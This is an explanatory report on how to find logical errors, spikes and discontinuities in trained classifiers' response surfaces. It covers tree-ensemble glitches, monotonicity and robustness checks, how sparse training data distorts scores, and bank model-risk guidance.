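# Logical errors and discontinuities in a trained classifier's response surface, and how to find them

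## What is a classifier's response surface, and what can be wrong with it?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as tumours into benign and malignant or messages into spam and not spam. In machine learning, a training procedure fits the sorting rule to examples whose categories people already know. The facts the classifier uses about each case are called features. Most classifiers turn the features into a numerical score, usually a probability, then compare it with a cutoff, called the threshold, to choose the category, or label.

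A classifier's response surface is its score as a function of all its input features, over every possible input. For example, a bank's classifier might estimate the probability of repayment from two features, an applicant's yearly income and their debts as a share of that income, and the bank might lend when this score is 0.80 or above. If the two features are the axes of a flat plane, every possible applicant is a point on the plane, including applicants the bank has never met, and the score is the height of the surface above that point. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes, which in this example is where the surface crosses 0.80. With more than two features, the whole surface can't be drawn, but the definition stays the same.

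In a course notebook, Hall (2020) built a credit model from the records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. The model has 24 features, mostly bills and payments, and its score is the probability of default, so a high score is bad. The cutoff is about 0.23. The safest customer in the validation data scored 0.038. When Hall changed that customer's latest repayment status to a two-month delay and left the other 23 features alone, the score rose to 0.589 and the label flipped. The real customer and the hypothetical one are both points on the model's response surface.

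### Steps and slopes

The shape of the surface depends on the kind of classifier. A decision tree is a branching series of comparisons, each between one feature and a fixed number, and every branch ends in a constant. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many such trees. Three tiny trees are enough for the loan example. The first contributes 0.50 if debts are at most 40% of income and 0.40 otherwise. The second contributes 0.20 for incomes up to $50,000 and 0.12 above. The third contributes 0.14 for incomes up to $50,400 and 0.23 above. Their sums are:

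| Income | Debts up to 40% of income | Debts above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| $50,000 to $50,400 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Above $50,400 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The surface consists of six flat terraces with vertical walls between them. At $50,000 the score drops by 0.08 between two incomes one cent apart, and bringing the incomes closer together does not shrink the drop. A place where the score jumps like this, however small the change in input, is called a discontinuity. Some walls are not part of the decision boundary, because applicants with heavy debts face the same jumps in score but the bank refuses them on both sides of each jump.

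Practical ensembles have far more places where the output can jump. Hall's model may grow to 150 trees with up to 63 comparisons in each, which allows up to 9,450 jumps. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025), a paper on ensembles that average their trees, describes functions of this kind as piecewise constant. The flat regions are intervals when there is one feature, but they can have arbitrarily complicated shapes when there are several. The surface stays flat beyond the last threshold, so an applicant earning $5 million gets the same 0.85 as one earning $51,000.

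A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple curved or bent function, and the response surfaces of standard networks have no sudden jumps. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, where they say that tree ensembles have sharp discontinuities but feed-forward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output, do not.

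A continuous surface can still be very steep. Suppose the score follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 50))), where x is income in thousands of dollars. With k = 1, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.95 over about $5,900. With k = 1,000, it makes the same rise in under $6, which for an applicant a few dollars short has practically the same effect as a jump. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input anywhere on the surface. For this curve it is k/4, which is 0.25 when k = 1 and 250 when k = 1,000. A surface with even one true jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

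A smooth response surface can also be wrong, because real patterns sometimes have jumps. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that smoothing the pattern in the training data made tree models a good deal less accurate but hardly affected neural networks. This suggests that the real patterns were irregular and that the networks had been missing the irregular part. The advantage of trees looks less secure now. In *MultiTab* (2025), a broad comparison on tabular data, plain neural networks lost the most accuracy on irregular patterns, but XGBoost, a widely used package for tree ensembles, also had one of the largest drops. Choosing between trees and neural networks probably affects the kind of faults more than whether there are any.

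### Wrong answers, spikes and logical errors

An applicant with an income of $70,000 and light debts scores 0.85, gets the loan and fails to repay. The predicted label was wrong, but the response surface may still be sound, because 15 in every 100 such applicants will default if the scores are accurate. Finding an ordinary wrong answer like this on a test case requires knowing the outcome, and one such error is weak evidence about the classifier.

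A spike is a small region where the score differs sharply from the scores all around it. The strip between $50,000 and $50,400 is a downward spike. It can be found without outcome data by scoring inputs spaced closely enough that some fall inside the strip. The spike isn't necessarily a mistake, since a narrow lending or tax rule could conceivably apply to just those incomes.

A logical error is an output, or a set of outputs, that breaks a rule the task is known to obey. The bank may be sure that a higher income, all else equal, never makes repayment less likely. This kind of rule is called monotonicity, meaning that raising a given feature never lowers the score. Suppose two applicants both have debts at 30% of income. The one earning $49,900 scores 0.84 and gets the loan, while the one earning $50,200 scores 0.76 and does not. Either result might look reasonable alone, but together they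 break the rule, so the bank can detect the error without waiting to see who repays.

Chandra and colleagues describe a similar case in university admissions, where applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 are rejected but one with 8.65 is accepted. They call this pattern a glitch, meaning that the score abruptly rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, across three nearby inputs ordered along one feature. They also found a glitch in an XGBoost model they had trained to tell malignant from benign breast masses. One feature describes how many dents the cell outlines have, and more dents usually make cancer more likely. With the other features fixed at certain values, the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell sharply and then rose sharply as the number of dents increased within a tiny range. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

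The two notions overlap but are not the same. The strip in the loan model is both a spike and a logical error, but a score that fell slowly as income rose from $50,000 to $90,000 would break the same rule without a spike. This report uses "fault" for any logical error, spike or unwanted discontinuity, but not for an ordinary wrong answer.

### Why good accuracy can hide a fault

People usually judge a classifier by holding back some labelled cases during training and counting how many it gets right. These held-out cases normally come from the same pool as the training cases, so they are also scarce in sparse regions, the parts of the input space with few or no training points. The test therefore provides the least evidence about how the classifier behaves in those regions.

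Suppose a region holds 0.1% of all cases and the classifier is wrong on every one of them. Accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 82.0% to 81.9%. A test set the size of Hall's validation data, 8,940 customers, would contain about nine cases from the region. The standard error of accuracy measured on that many customers is about 0.4 points, so the loss is too small to distinguish from sampling error. If the region held only 0.01% of cases, the test set would have a 41% chance of containing none of them. A lender with a million applications would still make 1,000 wrong decisions in the 0.1% region, or 100 in the 0.01% region.

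The loan strip would lower overall accuracy even less, because some of the applicants the bank refuses there would have defaulted, and those refusals count as correct. If 84% of applicants in the strip would repay, refusing them all instead of approving them all lowers accuracy there from 84% to 16%. If the strip contains 0.1% of all applicants, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.07 percentage points.

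Measurements show the same concentration, although the clearest come from models that predict quantities instead of labels. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), the worst tenth of a tree ensemble's predictions accounted for 39.7% of the total error. Those samples had on average 8 other samples within a kilometre, against 87 for the rest. In *zScore-N* (2026), a neural network computes reputation scores for cryptocurrency wallets. Its typical error was 0.53 points in the well-covered middle of the data and 2.65 in a sparse band at the low end. But the band held only 28 test wallets, against 9,543 in the middle, so it contributed little of the total squared error, and the fivefold ratio is rough.

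In medical imaging, the effect is called hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues and gives the example of a system with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer.

Even when a classifier's average error is low, it can make large errors outside regions where training data is thin. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes three networks trained on a task with built-in cutoffs. Their average error, which measures how far predicted probabilities lie from the true ones, was at most 0.0003 bits, and the passing threshold was 0.01. A cruder predictor that used only part of the input had an average error of 0.0135 bits. But on specially constructed test cases, the networks did worse than the crude predictor. Each network's largest error was about 0.25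 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the crude predictor and a permitted maximum of 0.02. A separate count on related networks found nearly all the misread categories in a band around the cutoffs, including 57 of 58 in one run.

Two classifiers with similar accuracy can respond very differently to small changes in their inputs. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) compares two copies of a speech classifier with nearly identical validation accuracy. One copy had 5.21 times as many nearby inputs that changed the label, but four recordings accounted for the difference. That same copy had more correctly labelled recordings with no such neighbour. Local measures can therefore mislead too, because a total doesn't show whether the label changes are concentrated in a few recordings.

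In Hall's credit data, a tree ensemble beat a simple linear model on average (0.432 against 0.440 on log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, so lower is better), but it mislabelled 387 customers whom the linear model labelled correctly. One had a credit limit of 440,000 Taiwan dollars, six months without any spending and a single payment of 162,000. The ensemble gave this customer a default probability of 0.30 and the linear model gave 0.05. The customer did not default. Most of the 387 were much closer calls. The cutoff was 0.23, and half of the ensemble's scores were 0.26 or below. An investigator can use the list to decide where to look, but it does not by itself establish a fault.

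### Where the practice comes from

People looked for such faults long before the current generation of classifiers. Statisticians have long plotted residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual values, to find the cases a regression gets badly wrong. Software engineers feed programs unusual inputs to make them fail. Banks tested their models too, because their regulators expected it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, divided validation into three parts: checking that a model's design is sound, monitoring it in use (which can include benchmarking it against alternatives), and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. Under the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*,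 banks were to examine a model's behaviour over a range of inputs, including extreme values, to find the limits within which it works, which comes close to exploring its response surface.

By 2018, people working on machine learning were combining these habits. In *Practical Techniques for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Hall, Gill and Chan (2018) warned that small changes in input can change predictions drastically, especially outside the range of the training data. That September, Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Machine Learning* (2018) recorded discussions at a research retreat about finding errors in data and model together.

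Hall and Burt (2019), in the short primer *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, grouped this work under the name "model debugging" and traced it to model risk management, traditional diagnostics and software testing. They describe four families of methods: sensitivity analysis (simulating inputs of interest and inspecting the predictions), residual analysis, comparison with simple and trusted benchmark models, and security audits using known attacks. Hall, Curtis and Pandey later covered the subject in a textbook, *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023). In its chapter *Selecting and Debugging XGBoost Models*, they write that accuracy on a static test set is only correlated with real-world performance and is a weak indicator of stability.

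On April 17, 2026, the three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the same three parts of validation and covers classifiers of the kind described here but not generative AI. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not following it. Its examples of testing include using data from outside the training sample and from later periods, but it drops the 2011 instruction to try extreme inputs.

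## When is an abrupt change an error and when is it a real pattern?

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that a classifier on real-valued features cannot keep its label constant within a distance ε of every input, however small ε is, unless it gives every input the same label. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label must change at some point, and around that point there are differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close together.

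An abrupt change is often intended. A university that admits everyone with a grade of 8.5 or more treats 8.49 and 8.50 differently on purpose. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes the classifier's own decision boundary from the true boundary, where the correct label changes. A label change is right where the two coincide. People know the true boundary only through cases with known labels, so they judge an abrupt change by indirect evidence, such as a rule about the task, the labels of nearby training cases or an expert's opinion.

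Some researchers have weakened the requirement that labels stay constant so that a useful classifier can meet it. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the requirement only to inputs where the classifier's confidence is at least δ, and rates a classifier by the smallest δ for which the requirement holds. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra answer, in effect "abstain", for inputs too close to the boundary. Under both definitions, a jump directly from one confident answer to another is still a violation.

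### Four definitions

In the table, s(x) is the score for input x, f(x) is the label and d is a distance between inputs.

| Term | Inputs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness violation | x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε | f(x) ≠ f(x′) |
| Monotonicity violation in feature i | x and x′, identical except that xᵢ > x′ᵢ | s(x) < s(x′) |
| Sensitivity to a set of features F | x and x′, identical outside F | f(x) ≠ f(x′) |
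| Glitch in feature i | x⁻, x and x⁺, identical except that x⁻ᵢ < xᵢ < x⁺ᵢ | s(x) is below both s(x⁻) and s(x⁺), or above both |

A robustness violation is a pair of inputs that are within a stated small distance of each other but receive different labels. The tester chooses both the distance and how to measure it. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) rescale every feature to between 0 and 1 and define the distance as the largest change in any one feature. With a distance limit of ε = 0.05, every feature can change by up to 5% of its range at once. The definition does not depend on whether the labels are correct, so even a correct cutoff produces violations.

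Identifying a monotonicity violation requires outside knowledge of which features should raise the score. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. In those settings, any violation is an error, however small. In other settings, the expected relationship may hold only roughly or not at all.

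Sensitivity to a feature is a fault if the feature should have no influence at all, such as an applicant's sex in a lending decision. Otherwise it may be legitimate, because the definition lets the chosen features change by any amount, and a useful feature ought to be able to change the label somewhere. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) also distinguish weak reversals from confident ones, using a two-tree model that recommends television shows. Raising one feature from 14 to 17 flips the label, but the probability only goes from 0.25 to 0.67. Raising a different feature from 6 to 8 takes it from 0.99996 to 0.00005. They therefore add a margin p to the definition, requiring one input to score at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p, so a large p leaves only the confident reversals.

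Even a confident reversal can be uninformative if the inputs don't resemble real data. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a similar margin but point out that the definition ignores real data. For a tree ensemble trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits, one pair of inputs, labelled 3 and 8, consisted of two meaningless blobs. In another pair, both images looked like a 3, but changing 20 pixels made the model confidently answer 8. Only the second pair shows a weakness that could matter. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) go beyond a yes-or-no answer by dividing the input space into regions and counting those where the label is sensitive.

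A glitch violates both robustness and monotonicity, so a monotone classifier has none. In the admissions example of Chandra and colleagues, the rejected grade of 8.6 and the accepted 8.65 violate robustness if ε is at least 0.05. The accepted 8.65 and the rejected 8.7 violate monotonicity, because the better applicant is rejected. If the university had preferred low grades, 8.6 and 8.65 would have violated monotonicity instead. Someone looking for glitches therefore needs to know only that the rule runs in one direction over that short stretch, not which direction.

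### The magnitude of a glitch

Chandra and colleagues measure how abrupt a glitch is by dividing the smaller of its two jumps by the distance between the outer inputs:

magnitude = min(|s(x) − s(x⁻)|, |s(x) − s(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ)

In the admissions example, the output is 0 for rejection and 1 for acceptance, so both jumps are 1. The width is 8.7 − 8.6 = 0.1, and the magnitude is 1/0.1 = 10. In the loan model from the previous section, the score drops by 0.08 at $50,000 and rises by 0.09 at $50,400, so the magnitude is 0.08/400, or 0.0002 per dollar. Because the magnitude is calculated from the smaller jump, it is low for a large drop with almost no recovery, which is nearly an ordinary step.

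On a continuous surface, the Lipschitz constant L limits how large a glitch can be. Let a be the distance from x⁻ to x and b the distance from x to x⁺, so that the whole width is a + b. By the definition of L, the first jump is at most La and the second at most Lb. The smaller jump is then at most L times the shorter of the two distances, which cannot exceed half the width. Dividing by the width gives

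magnitude ≤ L/2.

The V-shaped score s(x) = |x| reaches this limit. Here L = 1, and the inputs −1, 0 and 1 give two jumps of 1 over a width of 2, so the magnitude is one half.

A surface without glitches can still have a huge Lipschitz constant. Chandra and colleagues show this with the function eˣ, which has no glitches because it always rises. Between x and x + 1 it rises by about 1.72eˣ, which grows without limit, so no finite L exists. Scores between 0 and 1 can also change steeply without glitches. The steeper of the two loan curves in the previous section had L = 250, which would permit a glitch of magnitude 125, but it has no glitches because it never reverses direction.

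The bound is therefore useful for a neural network with a known, small L, but not for tree ensembles, which have no finite L. Chandra and colleagues looked for glitches in tree ensembles.

### Are robustness violations mostly false alarms?

Chandra and colleagues argue that robustness checks flag too much proper behaviour and that glitches are a better sign of trouble. To separate proper jumps from improper ones, they looked at the training labels near each robustness violation. They call a violation anticipated if two training cases within ε of the test point have different labels, since the data also change label there. It is unanticipated if there are cases to compare and they all agree, and inconclusive if there is no pair to compare. The method assumes that the training labels are right. If they are wrong, an "anticipated" violation may be an error the classifier learned from them.

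Chandra and colleagues' main example is a 60-tree model that Chen and colleagues had trained on ijcnn1, a public benchmark with 22 features. A checking tool found 258 robustness violations near 2,200 test points; 35 were anticipated, 137 unanticipated and 86 inconclusive. Chandra and colleagues conclude that robustness checks could have a substantial rate of false alarms. But the anticipated cases are the smallest group in this example, at 14% of all violations and 20% of those that the labels could classify as anticipated or unanticipated.

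The table gives their counts for all ten models and the anticipated share calculated from those counts. "Robust" models are trained to withstand worst-case small changes in the input. The last column gives the number of glitches within the same distance of the test points.

| Model | ε | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Share anticipated | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 0.278 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 95% | 1 |
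| Breast cancer, standard | 0.067 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 87% | 1 |
| Diabetes, robust | 0.036 | 389 | 2 | 1 | 99% | 23 |
| Diabetes, standard | 0.004 | 349 | 2 | 1 | 99% | 15 |
| ijcnn1, robust | 0.004 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 14% | 34 |
| ijcnn1, standard | 0.004 | 133 | 217 | 46 | 34% | 31 |
| Web spam, robust | 0.004 | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0% | 0 |
| Web spam, standard | 0.004 | 10 | 96 | 19 | 8% | 72 |
| "Binary", robust | 0.004 | 784 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
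| "Binary", standard | 0.004 | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 99.5% | 0 |

Across all the models, 80% of the violations were anticipated, which seems to support the claim, but the two "binary" models account for more than half of all violations, and the results for the ijcnn1 and web spam models go against the claim. The counts also include repeats. The tests used 100 points per feature, which makes 800 for diabetes, a data set with only 768 cases.

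Four of the rows have a more serious problem. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) found that any two diabetes cases with different labels differ by at least 0.11 in some feature, with features scaled from 0 to 1. But two cases that both lie within 0.036 of the same test point can differ by at most 0.072 in any feature. Under the definition as printed, neither diabetes model could have any anticipated violations, yet the table lists 389 and 349.

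The same doubt applies to the "binary" rows. Their tree count of 1,000 matches that of a model in Chen and colleagues that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that MNIST training images of different digits always differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel, while a radius of 0.004 allows a difference of only 0.008. These models use fewer than half of the pixels, which could bring some images closer together, but hardly that close. Perhaps the comparison with training labels used a different radius or scaling from the table's.

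Without those four rows, 30% of the violations were anticipated and 52% were unanticipated. These figures do not support the view that robustness checks mostly raise false alarms. The rate seems to depend on the data, especially on how far apart the classes are.

Yang and colleagues prove that if cases from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to any change smaller than r, although training may not find it. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Moving a real case by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so its label stays the same. For handwritten digits, a label that flips after a tiny change to a genuine image is the classifier's error, since nothing in the data requires the flip.

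Classes are often closer together in tabular data. In 5 of the 13 data sets that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, some cases with almost the same features had different labels, mostly where every feature was binary. To separate the classes, they had to remove 21% of the cases from a credit data set and 32% from one on reoffending. In data like these, the conflicting labels of nearby cases come from the task or how the data were coded, so robustness violations near them are weak evidence against the classifier.

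The glitch counts are lower than the violation counts in every row, but this doesn't show that glitches are a more accurate warning. Chandra and colleagues did not sort glitches into anticipated and unanticipated, so the table contains no false-alarm rate for them. Looking only for glitches can also miss many violations. The robust web spam model had 333 unanticipated robustness violations and no glitches.

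The evidence against monotonicity checks is weaker. In samples of 10,000 random inputs, between 0.6% and 35% violated monotonicity, depending on the model. Chandra and colleagues judged by inspection that many of these violations fitted the training data, but they did not count how many did.

### The breast-cancer glitch

Medical opinion, rather than training labels, supports the strongest single case in Chandra and colleagues, the breast-cancer glitch from the previous section. As the measure of dents in the cell outlines rises from 0.05069 to 0.05259 to 0.0539, with everything else fixed, the predicted likelihood of malignancy falls from 0.80 to 0.29, then rises to 0.71. With a cutoff of 0.5, the label changes from malignant to benign and back. The magnitude is the smaller jump, 0.418, divided by the width, 0.00321, which is about 130.

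The three oncologists judged the dip to be an anomaly, which is good evidence that no medical pattern explains it. Their judgment is weaker evidence that the dip could ever affect a patient, because the input they considered is impossible. It includes a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, and a standard error cannot be negative. It also gives the largest cells an area of 653.59, which is smaller than the average area of all the cells, 698.8.

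These impossible values may not matter, because a tree ensemble's score changes only when an input crosses a threshold. The negative number, for instance, should produce the same score as the smallest value in the training data, since a threshold below that value would not separate any training examples. The three scores therefore hold over a block of inputs, some of which might describe real patients, though Chandra and colleagues do not report whether any do.

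### Scaling, related features and real oscillations

The magnitude of a glitch depends on the units. The loan strip's magnitude is 0.0002 if income is in dollars and 0.2 if it is in thousands of dollars. Chandra and colleagues rescale features to run from 0 to 1 before comparing models, but this makes the magnitude depend on the most extreme case in the data. If incomes run from zero to $200,000, the strip is 0.002 wide and its magnitude is 40. Adding one applicant who earns $5 million would raise the magnitude to 1,000, although nothing would change for anyone near the strip. Rankings of glitches across different features or data sets therefore partly reflect the scaling.

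The definition also varies only one feature at a time, while real features often change together. A larger cell has a larger radius, perimeter and area. Changing only the radius produces a cell that cannot exist. Following a cell as it grows would require changing all three, which the definition doesn't cover. Chandra and colleagues leave glitches in several features at once to future work.

Finally, some true relations both rise and fall. Being very underweight and being very overweight are both bad for health, so a correct classifier may label people high risk, then low, then high again as weight increases. The formal definition of a glitch sets no maximum width, so a search could report this correct pattern as a glitch. If the score falls by 0.4 and recovers over 60% of the weight scale, the magnitude is 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.001 that Chandra and colleagues used when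 they searched whole response surfaces with an exact solver.

In 14 of the 15 models they searched this way, the largest magnitude found was 0.26 or less, though some searches ran out of time. If the feature is scaled from 0 to 1, a glitch of magnitude 0.26 that covers a hundredth of the feature's range can have at most 0.0026 as the smaller of its two jumps. Many of the reported glitches must therefore be wide or shallow. On the same scale, the breast-cancer glitch would have a magnitude of at least 0.42, since its width could not exceed 1.

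Narrow oscillations can also be real patterns. In one of the ijcnn1 glitches that Chandra and colleagues plotted, nearby training cases supported both the label change and its reversal. They say glitches usually, but not always, indicate inconsistency, and recommend examining each one further. They also suspect that most glitches arise where training data are missing, but have not tested this.

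## How do thin and oddly coded parts of the training data produce spikes?

Training fits a classifier's scores to the available cases, so a single case can change the score a lot where there are few others. Where there are no cases, the score depends entirely on what the classifier learned elsewhere. Tree ensembles and neural networks fill these gaps in different ways.

### How far one training case can move a leaf

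XGBoost, the package behind the breast-cancer model, adds up its trees' outputs as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 0 means a probability p of 0.5. It converts the sum to a probability at the end. Each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* derives the best value for a leaf, the end of a branch:

leaf value = −G / (H + λ)

The loss measures how badly the current scores fit the labels. G and H are the sums of its first and second derivatives over the training cases in the leaf, and λ is a penalty on large leaf values. With the usual logistic loss, a case with current probability p and label y (1 or 0) adds p − y to G and p(1 − p) to H. A positive case at p = 0.5 therefore adds −0.5 to G and 0.25 to H, which gives these leaf values:

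| Positive cases in the leaf | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.92 |

Without the penalty, one case moves the score as far as a hundred cases do, but with the default penalty (λ = 1) it moves the score about a fifth as far.

A second default setting prevents leaves with only one case. XGBoost rejects a split if H on either side would be below the minimum leaf weight of 1. At p = 0.5, each case adds 0.25 to H, so a leaf needs at least four cases. At p = 0.9 it needs 12, and at p = 0.99 it needs 102. The rule therefore allows the smallest leaves where the model is least certain, which is often near the decision boundary.

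The minimum also limits how often trees can isolate the same few cases. XGBoost multiplies each leaf value by a learning rate, 0.3 by default, so four positive cases starting at p = 0.5 gain 0.3 in log-odds and move to p = 0.574. Their combined weight falls to 0.98, which is below the minimum, so the next tree can't give the same four a leaf of their own.

If an analyst sets the minimum to zero, only λ limits the lone case's effect, and it mostly delays that effect. If every tree isolates the case, its predicted probability is 0.72 after 10 trees and 0.96 after 100. The same thing happens if the case has the wrong label.

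### Combinations that never occur

Many sparse regions are unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose a model starts from log-odds of 0, one tree adds 1.5 for feature A, and another adds 1.5 for feature B. No training case has both. The probabilities are:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| A present | 0.82 | 0.95 (no training cases) |

The model is most confident in the one cell where it has no data. The 0.95 may be right, since the two effects may add together. But if A and B are two signs of the same fact, having both should raise the probability only slightly above 0.82.

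The value in the empty cell also depends on how the trees are arranged. A single tree could first check for A and give log-odds of 1.5 if it is present, then check for B only among the remaining cases. This tree would match the two-tree model in all three cells with data, but give a probability of 0.82 in the empty one. Testing accuracy on cases from the occupied cells could not distinguish the two models.

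Averaging trees limits the effect without removing it. Suppose the three occupied cells are equally common and a forest averages the probabilities from one tree that splits on A and one that splits on B. Each tree outputs 0.82 if its feature is present and 0.66 (the average of 0.50 and 0.82) if it is absent. The forest then gives 0.74 for A or B alone and 0.82 for both. The empty cell, where both features are present, still gets the highest score, but that score can't exceed the highest output of any single tree.

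Tabular data usually has many empty cells, which are combinations of feature values with no training examples. By default, XGBoost groups the values of each numerical feature into at most 256 bins, so two numerical features can define 65,536 cells. The 30,000 customers in Hall's credit data could occupy at most 46% of them, and the 24 features in Hall's model define far more cells than two do.

Researchers disagree about how trees behave on unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, by Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), says that trees that predict quantities are often overconfident when the data shift. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggests the reverse for boosted trees, presuming that unfamiliar inputs land in leaves with mixed labels, where predictions are less confident.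 Both can happen in one model. An input that combines several strong signals gets an extreme score, as in the empty cell above, while one that lands in mixed leaves gets a moderate score.

### Neural networks between and beyond the data

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The raw output of such a network, before conversion to a probability, consists of flat pieces joined at bends. If the true relation is a curve f, a straight piece that meets f at both ends of an interval of width h can differ from it by up to h² × max|f″|/8 within the interval, where f″ is the second derivative. For f(x) = x², the largest error is 0.0625 when h = 0.5 and 0.25 when h = 1.

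Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² with small networks that could bend at most twelve times. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly helped training put the bends in the right places. Where data is sparse, the pieces between bends stay long and the network can miss the curve by a wide margin, usually across a broad region rather than in a narrow spike.

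Beyond the data, ReLU networks can become extremely confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this in three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and its raw output for each class is a linear function within each region.
2. If an input moves away from the origin along a straight line, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
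3. In that region, the gap between the leading class and the others keeps growing in proportion to distance. The function that turns raw outputs into probabilities therefore pushes the leading class towards 1.

For example, if the log-odds start at 0 and rise by 0.2 per unit of distance, the probability is 0.88 after 10 units, 0.98 after 20 and 0.99995 after 50. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same slopes in the final region. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help, because confidence is high where there is no training data. Hein and colleagues contrast this with a classifier built from bumps centred on the training points. Far from every training point, the bumps fade to nothing, so the classifier assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities.

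The theorem does not specify how far from the training data the trouble starts, and it does not apply directly to inputs with fixed limits, such as pixels between 0 and 1. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports an opposite tendency, in which predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs moved further from the training data. That constant was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for the loan model would be roughly the overall repayment rate. The two results are compatible, because Hein and colleagues describe a limit at infinite distance, which realistic inputs may never approach.

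Other researchers have tried to remove the overconfidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the network's fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights, which keeps confidence far from the training data below a limit less than 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, point out that such networks can still be too confident there, and their extension makes confidence fall to its minimum.

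Layer normalisation is a common component that rescales the signals inside a network. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In the paper's experiments with networks of ordinary size, outputs levelled off with the layer and grew linearly without it. These networks predicted quantities rather than classes, and a classifier with bounded output can still be highly confident. For example, log-odds that level off at 5 give a probability of 0.993.

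Smoother alternatives to ReLU do not reliably fix the problem either. Rocha and colleagues measured a network of GELU units and found that its output diverged from the true function on both sides, even though GELU itself flattens out on one side.

### Thin data without fragility

Thin data doesn't necessarily make a classifier fragile at the training points themselves. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study what they call normal-aligned classifiers. Near each training point, the output of such a classifier changes only as the input moves along the line from the origin through that point. They call a data set sparse, relative to a family of models, if the family includes normal-aligned classifiers whose fit to any one training case can change without affecting the fit to the others. In effect, such a classifier matches each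 training case to its own template.

Walker and colleagues prove that on sparse data, if the slopes and offsets at the training points are limited in size, the classifier with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned. They prove that under a further constraint it also maximizes the distance from each training point to a label change, as estimated from the slope at that point. In their experiments, alignment weakened when they added altered copies of the training images and strengthened when they used larger networks. They report that encouraging alignment in a method for tabular data made it more robust to worst-case changes in the input.

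The theorems describe the surface only at the training points and place no limit on spikes between them. A classifier could therefore pass every robustness check around its training cases and still have faults elsewhere.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training data cannot determine what happens outside the region they cover. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial that stays within 0.01 of it between −π and π. At 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. Training a model only on data between −π and π provides no evidence for choosing between the two functions.

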